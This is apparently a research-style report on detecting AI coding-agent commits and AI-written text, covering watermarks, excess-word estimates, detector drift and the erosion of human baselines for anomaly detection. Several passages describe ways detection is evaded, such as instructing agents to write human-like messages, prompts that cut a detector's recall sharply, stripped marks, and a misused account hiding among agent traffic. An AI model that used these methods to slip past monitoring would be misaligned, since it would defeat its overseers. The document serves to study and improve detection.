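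The researchers then tested how well the detectors worked when commit size could not help them. They paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, programming language and month, and in the same ranges for message length (such as 51 to 200 words), lines changed and files changed. On these pairs, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than chance. The word-based detector did slightly better, at 0.600. For Copilot, XGBoost's AUC fell less, from 0.824 to 0.692.

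Identifying marks left in Copilot's messages can easily inflate a detector's result. The messages often contain the line "Initial plan", and many carry a co-author trailer. Leaving both in raised the word-based detector's AUC on the matched Copilot pairs from 0.737 to 0.907.

Claude Code writes longer commit messages than most people do, but length is weak evidence about any one commit because some people write long explanations too. Length is also easy to change. Ghaleb points out that a developer could use a project's instruction file to tell an agent to write in a plain, human-like style, which takes far less effort than modifying the tool.

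### Unseen agents and later months

A detector in use will encounter agents that weren't in its training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left out one agent at a time, along with every repository in which it appeared, then tested the detector on that agent. XGBoost's AUC was 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. The word-based detector, which did best in the main test, dropped to 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.630 for Copilot, apparently because it had learned the vocabulary of particular agents.

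The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. XGBoost's threshold, set on the other four agents, caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, roughly 700 of 141,034. The AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Jules were much higher, at 0.893 or above, but they are based on few commits, and Claude Code's long messages in the training data may have raised them.

Known agents also change. The researchers trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and did not retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, fell to 0.61 by May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. Over much the same period, "Initial plan" lines became rarer and then recovered. In February 26.3% of Copilot's messages had one, but in April only 8.8% did. The researchers had removed agents' marks, but they think the way Copilot's work was merged still affected the shape of its messages.

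The unchanged detector's precision on Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The larger share meant that more of the flagged commits were Claude Code's by chance alone, so the higher precision doesn't show that the detector got better at recognizing them. It never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month.

Retraining helps in some cases. By August 2026, the word-based detector trained on June 2025 data had fallen to an AUC of 0.631 for Claude Code, while a version trained on data up to July 2026 reached 0.801. XGBoost improved less for Claude Code, from 0.705 to 0.752, and more training data did not clearly improve detection for Copilot.

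### Human commits have changed too

Commits from 2020 contain no coding-agent work, but they are an imperfect baseline for human commits today because people's commits have changed since then. Horikawa and colleagues compared commits from three periods in 1,224 repositories and found that human commit messages had tended to grow longer and that human changes touched more lines per file.

If an analyst compares today's agents with people in 2020, the difference has two parts:

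agents now − people then = (agents now − people now) + (people now − people then).

For Copilot, the median number of lines changed gives

26 − 16 = (26 − 21) + (21 − 16).

The change over time accounts for half of the ten-line gap for Copilot, but only 5 of the 44 lines for Claude Code. This split is rough because the medians mix projects of very different sizes, but it shows how an old baseline can exaggerate the difference between an agent's code and the code people write today.

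XGBoost likewise scored higher when the researchers trained it against older human commits. Its AUC was 0.841 with commits from 2023 and 2024, and 0.792 with commits from the agents' own period. An old baseline would also cause false alarms about people, because today's larger changes would look more unusual than they are.

Human commit messages were already growing longer before the studied agents appeared, while the number of lines per file hardly changed until the third period. Some of that later change may come from unmarked agent commits labeled as human, but contributors and project habits also changed, and the study can't separate these causes. Using recent human commits as a baseline avoids much of the effect of time, but it is harder to be sure that people wrote them.

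### Why other studies report higher scores

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) reported an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying which of five known agents had written a pull request. This does not contradict the results above, because the study had no human examples and so did not test whether its classifier could detect that an agent was involved. AgenTag, Ghaleb's follow-up in August, included human examples.

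| | Ghaleb, January | AgenTag, August | Horikawa and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of five agents? | Agent or person? | Agent or person? |
| What the detector judges | Pull request | Pull request | Single commit |
| Agents' share of the test | 100% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Main result | F1 of 0.972 | F1 of 0.89 | AUC of 0.859, precision of 0.332 |

The January score also depends heavily on one agent. Codex wrote 64.9% of the 33,580 pull requests and was easy to recognise. Claude Code wrote only 1.4%, and the classifier found 57% of its pull requests. If each agent counts equally, the average F1 falls to about 0.89. The October study, by contrast, excludes Codex, and Claude Code accounts for 83% of its agent commits.

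Some of the January result came from marks. The most important measurement in January was the share of multi-line commit messages, and a trailer can make a one-line message count as multi-line. AgenTag found that 84% of Devin's commit messages had several lines before Ghaleb removed the marks and only 28% did afterwards. Removing the marks hurt detection of Claude Code the most, lowering its F1 from 0.717 to 0.446 in a text-only version of the test. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by its trailer, so a classifier that can read the trailer is partly reading the label it is meant to predict.

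AgenTag scored 0.89 at telling agents from people using pull request descriptions, commit messages, code and other measurements. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description. On repositories outside the training data, where every project had both agents and people, it scored 0.81. A pull request gives a detector much more text than a commit with a ten-word message. Using commit messages alone, AgenTag scored 0.769 on balanced pull requests, close to the 0.780 that the best detector in the October study scored on balanced commits.

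That score is a weighted F1, the average of each class's F1 weighted by class size. It can be misleading when one class is rare. On the full test set, the word-based detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919 despite a precision of 0.332. A detector that labelled every commit human would score about 0.912 on the same data.

### Does knowing the author help a reviewer?

None of these three studies tests whether knowing who wrote a change helps find problems in it. They label changes by authorship but don't record which ones were faulty or malicious.

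The kernel's maintainers argued about this question from experience. Kroah-Hartman wanted the tag to signal that he should review a patch as AI-assisted work. Another maintainer didn't care about statistics on AI use but wanted to know how to review the patch at hand. An opponent called the tag noise and doubted that it was a good guide to how intensely to review a patch. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whichever tools they use. These are informed opinions, but nobody in the discussion compared reviews done with and without knowing whether AI was used.

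The label alone probably wouldn't help much with finding faults. Suppose agents write 5.9% of commits and their commits are faulty twice as often as people's. Agents would then write about 11% of the faulty commits, and a reviewer who checked only their work would miss the other 89%. Checking agent commits would still be a reasonable use of time, since the reviewer would find about 11% of the faulty commits by checking about 6% of all commits.

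The advantage mostly disappears if the label comes from a detector. At the precision and recall of the word-based detector, the reviewer would have to check 8.9% of commits to find the same 11% of faults. Checking 8.9% of commits at random would find 8.9% of the faults. This assumes that faults depend only on who wrote the commit. A detector that favours large changes might find more faults because a large change has more room for mistakes, but the reviewer could then sort commits by size and ignore authorship.

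Marks are even less useful against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can leave them out. They could do harm if reviewers came to treat unmarked code as safer.

The kernel's current rules put more weight on evidence about the patch. A developer who uses an AI assistant to find and fix a bug should have it try to demonstrate the bug with a test, check that the fix works, and state plainly what it could not build or test. A maintainer can check these things without knowing who wrote the code.

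Authorship could still help a detector that compares new commits with past ones. A 73-word message and a 60-line change are ordinary for Claude Code but unusual for a human, so separate baselines for agents and humans might prevent many false alarms. To test this, researchers could plant faulty and malicious changes among real commits and compare how many the detector catches with pooled and separate baselines at the same number of false alarms. They could also give groups of reviewers the same changes with correct, wrong or no authorship labels, then compare how many faults each group finds per hour.

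A record of origin may be most useful after someone finds a fault. If one version of an agent repeatedly makes the same dangerous mistake, a project could search for every other commit by that version. The kernel's original tag, which named the model, would have allowed this for the commits that carried it. "Assisted-by: LLM" would have narrowed the search only to AI-assisted commits. LPAR objects that without any tag, nobody can readily tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect.

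## Using older human writing as a reference for documents

Reports, emails and articles often lack even the author field that a commit has, and several people and programs may have changed the text. AI companies have begun to mark what their models write, but most existing documents are unmarked. Researchers therefore often compare new writing with text from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because people wrote nearly all of the older text. This baseline is useful for estimating how much of a large collection involved AI. It is much less reliable for judging a single document, and it becomes less reliable as people's writing changes.

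### Marks in files and text

Suppose a bridge inspector asks Anthropic's model Claude to turn her notes into a report with a diagram. If Claude creates the diagram as a PNG or JPEG file, it attaches a signed note recording that Claude made or processed the file. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The signature makes the note hard to forge. However, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the note.

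The report's text can carry a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. Normally a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method, in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check how closely the text matches the choices the key would have produced.

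A watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose, for simplicity, that every such choice is between two equally likely words. Text written without the key matches it half the time by luck, so 100 choices give about 50 matches, with a standard deviation of 5. Watermarked text matches all 100. If edits spoil half of the choices, about half of those still match by luck, leaving about 75 matches, which is 5 standard deviations above the number expected in unmarked text. After the same editing, a passage with only ten choices would have 7 or 8 matches, about 1.6 standard deviations above the expected five, which is weak evidence.

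A text watermark survives copying and pasting, and probably light editing, but not a complete rewrite. It is sparse in factual passages and code, where often only one word is correct. If the inspector writes the report herself and Claude corrects only the grammar, the few changed words may not carry enough of the watermark to detect. If she writes it in Spanish and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, so the text carries the full watermark even though all the findings are hers. The watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

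A missing watermark proves even less. The text may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or it may come from another company's model, which would use a different key. Few people can check for Claude's watermark, because Anthropic has so far limited its detector to groups such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output.

An edit history keeps successive versions of a document, usually with the account and time of each change. It could show that the inspector typed a paragraph over twenty minutes, or that 800 words appeared at once, but not where those words came from. If she copied the final text into a new file, the history would stay in the old one.

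### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, while older systems had a grace period that ended on 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

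This duty falls on the company that provides the AI system. Article 50(4) also requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest. Search Engine Journal notes that organisations using AI can't rely on the provider's hidden mark alone to meet their disclosure duties.

A voluntary code of practice with around 190 signatories supports the law. The rules exempt very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many emails are shorter than that.

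Adoption has been uneven. Anthropic now lists text watermarks for 19 Claude models, although the watermark may be unreliable on six older ones if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Around the time the rules took effect, OpenAI said it planned to extend its marks to text, but Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that the company had not explained how or when.

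Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that, according to the European Commission, the law does not require a label on content generated before 2 August 2026. Most AI text from the nearly four years between ChatGPT's release and that date therefore has no watermark, so a watermark detector can't distinguish it from human text. A company that built its human baseline from unmarked documents would include this AI text.

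### Measuring AI use by surplus words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the need for marks by adapting a method from studies of excess deaths. Those studies compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues did the same with words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they took the share p of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and projected the share for 2024:

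expected share in 2024 = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0).

If 10% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 11% in 2022, the formula projects 13% for 2024. If the word was becoming rarer, the formula projects its 2022 level, which makes any later surplus smaller and the estimate more conservative.

In 2024, "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. Almost all of that year's excess words were matters of style, whereas earlier surges, such as "Zika" in 2017 and "pandemic" during COVID, happened because researchers had new subjects to write about.

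A follow-up study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), fitted a straight line to five years of monthly data and projected that 33% of abstracts would contain "these" in December 2025. The actual share was 50%, or 17 more abstracts in every 100 than projected. Each abstract counts only once, however often it uses "these", so if the projection is right, at least 17 in every 100 must have had AI help.

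That bound is too low, because some abstracts with AI help would have contained "these" anyway. Let b be the share of abstracts with AI help, h the share of human abstracts that contain the word, and m the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The observed share f is then a mixture, just as in the pooled file-read logs:

f = (1 − b)h + bm.

Solving for b gives

b = (f − h) / (m − h).

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible b:

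b ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25.

At least 25% of the abstracts therefore had AI help.

Searching for a single word still misses every AI-assisted abstract that doesn't use it, so both studies also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. For 2024, Kobak and colleagues estimated the share of AI-assisted abstracts at 13.6% with a list of 291 rare words and 13.4% with a separate list of ten common ones. They reported the average, 13.5%, as a lower bound. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used a similar method and estimated 15.3% for civil engineering abstracts in the same year.

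Holzwarth and colleagues applied the tighter formula to word lists and chose the list that gave the highest bound. They treated the result as an estimate of actual use, because nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one word from a long enough list. In a simulation, the estimates were within two percentage points of the true values.

| Open-access biomedical papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
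|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with AI help | 11% or less | about 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers with AI help | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figures varied widely by country. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Such gaps may be misleading. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at deleting words that sound unnatural.

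### Why the method cannot identify one document

If the estimate of 68% for abstracts in December 2025 is right, 32 of every 100 abstracts had no AI help, and about 11 of those 32 would contain "these". Since 50 of the 100 contain the word, the other 39 had AI help. Finding "these" in an abstract therefore raises the probability of AI help only from 68% to about 79%. An editor who treated the word as proof would be wrong about roughly one in five of the authors who used it.

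Rarer words are stronger evidence. If "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, about 96% of the 2024 abstracts containing it were surplus. But few abstracts contain it, and a surplus doesn't show whether a model wrote the word or a person picked it up from reading AI text. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't identify individual abstracts.

AI-text detectors do try to judge single documents. However, *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) points out that researchers don't agree on what these detectors should find. Some definitions include any text that a model has modified, so a paper written in Korean and translated by a model could count as AI-generated. Geng and Poibeau also cite a test in which a detector wrongly flagged up to 8% of human-written abstracts. They recommend treating detector scores as a reference rather than a final judgment.

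### How the human reference ages

Detectors usually learn what human writing looks like from text written before 2022. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) measures what happens as such text gets older by pretending that language models spread after 2010. The study trained a detector on sentences from 2010 research abstracts and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, which people certainly wrote.

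The detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. Estimates for whole collections also rose. A widely used method that compares word frequencies with a fixed human sample put the AI share of the human sentences at 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020. The excess-word method should handle steady change better because it projects a trend, but would still fail if the trend changed direction.

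Abstracts from 2020 differ from those of 2010 in both subject and style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A detector could flag a human abstract as AI-written because of a new research topic or new phrasing. Human commits have changed in a similar way.

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to keep retraining the detector on current text, even though nobody knows which of that text is human. For a given year, the method works as follows:

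1. A language model rewrites abstracts from that year, which gives a set of texts known to be AI-generated.
2. The researchers add a mixed set of human and AI texts from the same year, without labels.
3. The detector estimates what share of the mixed set is AI-generated. If the estimate is 30%, it sets aside the 30% of texts that look most like AI.
4. It trains on the remaining texts as if they were human, then repeats the last two steps.

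This detector wrongly flagged about the same share of human sentences from 2010 (9.8%) as from 2020 (10.2%). For a version that also used labelled human text from the earlier period, the rate rose from 8.9% to 14.1%, perhaps because the old examples had become misleading. The first detector needs reliable examples only of AI text, so it might also suit system logs, where agent labels are more trustworthy than human ones. However, it was worse at catching AI text.

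When applied to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, fixed detectors trained on 2020 data estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adapted detector did. Nobody knows the true figure, but the result from 2010 to 2020 suggests that the lower estimate is closer. The estimate from Pangram, a commercial detector, was also near the lower one, so its extensive professional training may have limited such overestimation so far.

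AI text also changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram recognised only 34% of the model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI, though an update in May improved this considerably. Ren and colleagues also had a coding agent search for instructions that would make AI text look human. Pangram's recall fell from 96% to 27%, while a detector that adapted to the new text reached 93%. The adapted detector learned from known human text and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text, so it depended on a good human reference.

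### Thirteen detectors on edited manuscripts

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025, supplied by Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works. Each document had an original version by a non-native English speaker and a version edited by a native speaker. About half of the documents were academic manuscripts, and more than a third were admission documents. Company rules allowed editors to use AI only to check for mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation.

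The researchers ran 13 public detectors on both versions. The table shows the share of texts that five of them flagged as AI.

| Detector | Originals, 2018–2022 | Same texts after editing | Originals, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

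Nearly all the flags in the first two columns are false positives, because the documents date from before ChatGPT's release or the first weeks after it. The detectors' results differ greatly on the same texts, partly because the study used one threshold for all of them. But the threshold can't explain why the same editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more texts and MAGE fewer. Both were responding to the polish, since the authors and content had not changed.

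The last column is harder to interpret. Several detectors flagged more of the later originals than of the earlier ones, but MAGE flagged less than half as many. Park and colleagues treat the later originals as human, but nobody verified that. If some writers had used ChatGPT before submitting their manuscripts, some of the additional texts RoBERTa flagged would be correct detections. MAGE flagged the later originals about as often as it flagged earlier texts after editing, which would make sense if writers were already polishing their English, with or without AI.

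A detector can have few false positives and still be poor at telling AI text from human text. Binoculars flagged almost nothing here, but Geng and Poibeau cite a test on text from Claude in which its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### When people write and speak like AI

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a major conference on human-computer interaction. Words were getting longer and the prose denser before the 2024 conference, the first whose authors could have made wide use of ChatGPT. The paper concludes that AI sped up the change but did not start it. Anyone using a baseline that ends in 2022 might therefore attribute to AI some changes that would have happened anyway.

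People also seem to pick up words from AI. Kosch and colleagues describe a study by Yakura and colleagues that found words typical of ChatGPT becoming more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. The study attributed the rise to ChatGPT's release after comparing the actual trend with an estimate of the trend without ChatGPT. If researchers say "delve" aloud, some of them probably also write it without AI.

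Other writers avoid words associated with AI. Geng and Trotta, also cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that several well-known AI words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people had learned to recognise them, while "significant" kept rising. In the conference papers, typical AI words peaked around 2024 and then faded. A word could fade because people use AI less, because the models have improved or because authors are more careful.

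Holzwarth and colleagues can't tell whether borrowing or avoidance has the larger effect, but they expect both to be small compared with direct AI editing. That expectation seems reasonable for 2025, when their estimates roughly agreed with surveys of researchers, but it becomes harder to defend each year. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains that a word surplus shows how many abstracts depart from the earlier trend, but gives a minimum for AI use only under further assumptions about how people write.

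If human and AI writing became similar enough, no detector could separate them. Ren and colleagues express this limit through the total variation distance, which is 0 if two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. With equal weight on human and AI text, no detector can be more accurate than

(1 + distance) / 2.

At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector would be right only 60% of the time. Human and AI text are currently much easier to tell apart than that, at least in abstracts. Ren and colleagues could separate human and AI sentences almost perfectly with up-to-date training examples.

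### Finding a fabricated report

The bridge inspector from the earlier example visited the bridge and used Claude to write up her notes. If a colleague never left the office, invented his measurements and typed the report himself, a perfect authorship detector would flag her report and pass his.

Knowing that AI helped write a document also does little to narrow the search when most documents involve AI. Suppose one biomedical paper in 100 is fabricated and every fabricator uses AI. If 89% of all papers show signs of AI help, an editor who checked only those would find one fabricated paper in every 89, hardly better than one in 100. Good prose is also an unreliable sign of quality. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* cites a study in which medical abstracts written by ChatGPT were more readable than the originals but worse overall.

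Older records can still help if the comparison is about content. The colleague's measurements might differ from the bridge's last five inspections in ways that ageing steel can't explain, or match them too exactly. His company could also check whether he signed in at the site. Similarly, a journal can check whether a paper's references exist, whoever wrote the paper.

Evidence of authorship is more useful when it contradicts something stated in the document. If a report dated March 2024 carries Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, Claude processed the text long after the stated date. That would justify asking for the original file, although there may be an innocent explanation, such as a later translation.

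## How the human baseline is lost as agents produce more

Comparing new activity with human records works only while a company has enough of those records and knows which ones they are. A company can lose this human baseline in four ways: unmarked agent records get into the human set, agents come to outnumber people, people do their work through agents, and the baseline becomes outdated. These often happen together, and updating an old baseline with newer records lets in more agent records.

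### Unmarked agent records

In the file-reading example, agents made 30% of sessions and the labels missed 12% of those, so agent sessions made up 5% of the human set. Suppose the labels still miss 12% of agent sessions, but agents now make 60% of all sessions. In every 100 sessions, people make 40 and the labels miss about 7 of the agents' 60, so 15% of the human set comes from agents. When agents make 90% of sessions, that share rises to 52%.

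Real labels can miss far more than 12%. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace that agents leave, and by combining them found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from late 2025. Only 3.3% of these came from the agent's own account. A team that recognised agents by account name would have labelled the other 97% as human.

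Merging can remove the marks an agent leaves. Codex opened 814,522 of the pull requests in the AIDev dataset, yet Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits marked as its work. They attribute the gap to squashing, which erases the agent's credit when a maintainer accepts a change. Some tools leave almost no marks at all. Cursor's settings file appeared in 28,909 projects in a December 2024 snapshot, but the census could not attribute any commits to Cursor.

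People also hide their use of AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used it. The question covered all AI tools, so the share who hide their use of agents may be different.

### When agents are the majority

A company that never labels its records might rely on the median to keep agents from distorting a pooled baseline. This works only up to the median's breakdown point of 50%. If agents make 60% of sessions, the 40 human sessions in every 100 have the lowest file counts, so the median falls among the slower agent sessions, at about 303 files. Half of all sessions lie within 194 files of that median, so the scaled median absolute deviation is 1.4826 × 194, or about 288 files.

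The misused employee account that reads 200 files in an hour now scores (200 − 303) / 288, or about −0.4. An ordinary employee who reads 20 files scores about −1.0, so the misused account looks more normal than the ordinary one.

| Agents' share of sessions | Median | Score of an employee at 20 files | Score of the misused account at 200 | Score of an ordinary agent at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
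| 30% | 26 | −0.3 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 45% | 33 | −0.3 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| 60% | 303 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 386 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 0.1 |

At 90%, the detector flags the honest employee for reading too little and still does not flag the misused account. A baseline built from the mean and standard deviation also wrongly ranks the honest employee as more anomalous than the misused account, with scores of −1.1 and −0.2 respectively at 60%.

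The change can come much sooner if the detector learns from individual reads. For instance, it might count every read equally when learning which hours or folders are normal. Because an agent session contains 20 times as many reads as a human one, agents then supply half of all reads once they account for about 5% of sessions.

In some groups, agent records outnumber human ones long before they do on average. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. Some of these projects had only a handful of agent commits from experimental use, while in others agents had co-authored most of the commits. A detector trained on one of the latter would probably flag a person's short commit with a seven-word message as anomalous.

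### When people work through agents

Even perfect labels can't preserve the human baseline if people stop producing the records. An employee who used to open 20 files an hour may now ask an agent for a summary and open two. The agent's reads belong in the agent baseline, so the human baseline gets a tenth as many records from that employee as before.

A smaller set of human records is less reliable and causes more false alarms. It is also less typical of people's work, because people don't choose at random which tasks to give to agents. If a company bars agents from its salary files, employees will still open those files themselves, and salary-file reads will make up a growing share of human activity as agents take over other work. A burst of these reads could then look fairly ordinary.

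There is some evidence that agents take on a particular mix of tasks. In the projects that Khosravani and Mockus studied, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with fixing bugs, compared with 41.8% of people's. But the mix depends on how the agent submits its work. Among the work by the agent Devin that the researchers could classify by type, new features made up 45% of pull requests but only 21% of commits. A company therefore can't assume that people will be left with the same kind of work everywhere.

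Some projects have no history of human-only work to use as a baseline. Khosravani and Mockus found that 19 of 28 projects using the agent OpenHands had adopted it within 30 days of their creation. An employee who has had an agent since their first day in the job also lacks this baseline.

On the web, one human request can also turn into many automated ones. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the research engineer Sandi Besen gives the example of a person whose research agent runs about 20 searches to answer one question. Websites would receive all those visits from software and perhaps none from the person. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website. Cloudflare is a network company that sells tools for managing automated visitors,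 and the report doesn't separate the effect of agents from other causes.

### When the baseline grows old

A company can keep agent records out of its human baseline by using only records from before agents arrived, but those records describe how people used to work. Suppose employees now spend their time checking agents' summaries, which means opening 55 files an hour and glancing at each. On the old baseline they score (55 − 20) / 10 = 3.5, so an ordinary hour's work triggers an alert. People's commits and prose have also changed, though less.

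Newer records fix this but contain more unmarked AI work. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how quickly AI text is increasing on the web. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose by 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A sample from January 2025 would therefore be about 11% AI text, and one from August 2026 about 24%. Anyone who wants a human reference for current web writing has to use either old text or text mixed with AI writing, and both become less suitable each year.

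### How much agents and AI produce now

Studies of code count only visible marks of AI use, so their figures are minimums. Khosravani and Mockus looked at projects with at least one marked commit and excluded ordinary bots such as dependency updaters. In those projects, the marked share was 1.6% in December 2025 and more than four times that by March. Claude Code alone accounted for 10.8% of the August 2026 commits on which Horikawa and colleagues tested their detectors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted pull requests with traceable AI use, pooling the repositories in its sample.

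The share of projects that use agents can be much larger than the share of commits that agents write. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. A project can count as an adopter after a few agent commits, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many commits are human.

For web text, researchers have to use detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran two of them on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected the results for missed and wrongly flagged pages. They used pages archived before 2022 to help estimate how often the detectors wrongly flagged a page, so even this measurement depends on an old human baseline. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used one of the same detectors on English pages from the same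 archive but reported the share it flagged without correcting for errors.

| Records | Agent or AI share | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits in projects with a marked AI commit | 6.7% | March 2026 | Marks, Khosravani and Mockus |
| Submitted pull requests | 17.2% | April to June 2026 | Traceable use, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
| Web pages in all languages | About 24% | August 2026 | Corrected detectors, Visokay and colleagues |
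| English web pages | 10% | July 2026 | One uncorrected detector, Bestvater and colleagues |

The two web figures are further apart than they look, because Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8%. The correction could explain part of the gap, as could different standards for how much AI editing counts. Neither number should be treated as exact.

The share of pages with AI text also varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of website. In the corrected estimates, AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A human baseline for government writing is therefore much less contaminated by AI text than one for small-business marketing.

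AI text makes up a larger share of new material than of the whole archive. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their employer, Pew Research Center, cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that the dated pages are not a random sample. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a report by the company Graphite, estimates that 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. That estimate covers only articles and has stayed near 50% for five quarters. A detector that learns from each month's new documents therefore sees a higher share of AI text than one that learns from an archive.

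Figures for network traffic come from vendors and cover bots of all kinds. In mid-2026, Cloudflare's tracker, quoted in IBM's article, attributed 57.6% of requests to bots and 42.4% to people. Digital Applied (2026) explains that this covers requests for web pages on Cloudflare's own network, while another vendor, Imperva, estimated that 53% of all web traffic in 2025, including traffic from apps, was automated. The two figures can't be averaged because they measure different things.

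Neither measures AI agents. Bots also include search engine crawlers, which have visited websites in large numbers for decades, and VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests in Cloudflare's review of 2025. Weiss and colleagues nevertheless treat the point when bots passed half of all traffic as a threshold for "agent traffic". The bot share also depends on where a website's visitors come from. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* reports that bots make 9.2% of traffic from Mexico, while the state of Virginia, which has many data centres, produces 27% of all US bot traffic. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports Cloudflare's prediction that people could become a "rounding error", but Cloudflare benefits if customers believe it.

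None of these figures covers internal logs like those in the file-reading example, but two earlier figures allow a rough comparison. Elastic's coding agents produced about 240 logged events per user per day, many of them file reads, while the simulated office role in LEGION averaged nine file events a day. The jobs differ, but the gap suggests that agents may already produce most of the file reads in some companies.

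### Why sorting by content cannot restore the human set

If marks are missing, a company could run a detector over its unmarked records, remove those that look agent-made and keep the rest as human. Let a be the agents' share of all records, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate, the share of human records it wrongly removes. The agents' share of the records left over is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − f)].

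The best commit detector on Horikawa and colleagues' full test set had a recall of 0.497 and an implied false positive rate of about 6.3%. If both rates stay the same as agents come to write half of all commits, the detector will miss 50.3 of every 100 agent commits and keep 93.7 of every 100 human ones, so agents will have written 35% of the commits that remain after filtering.

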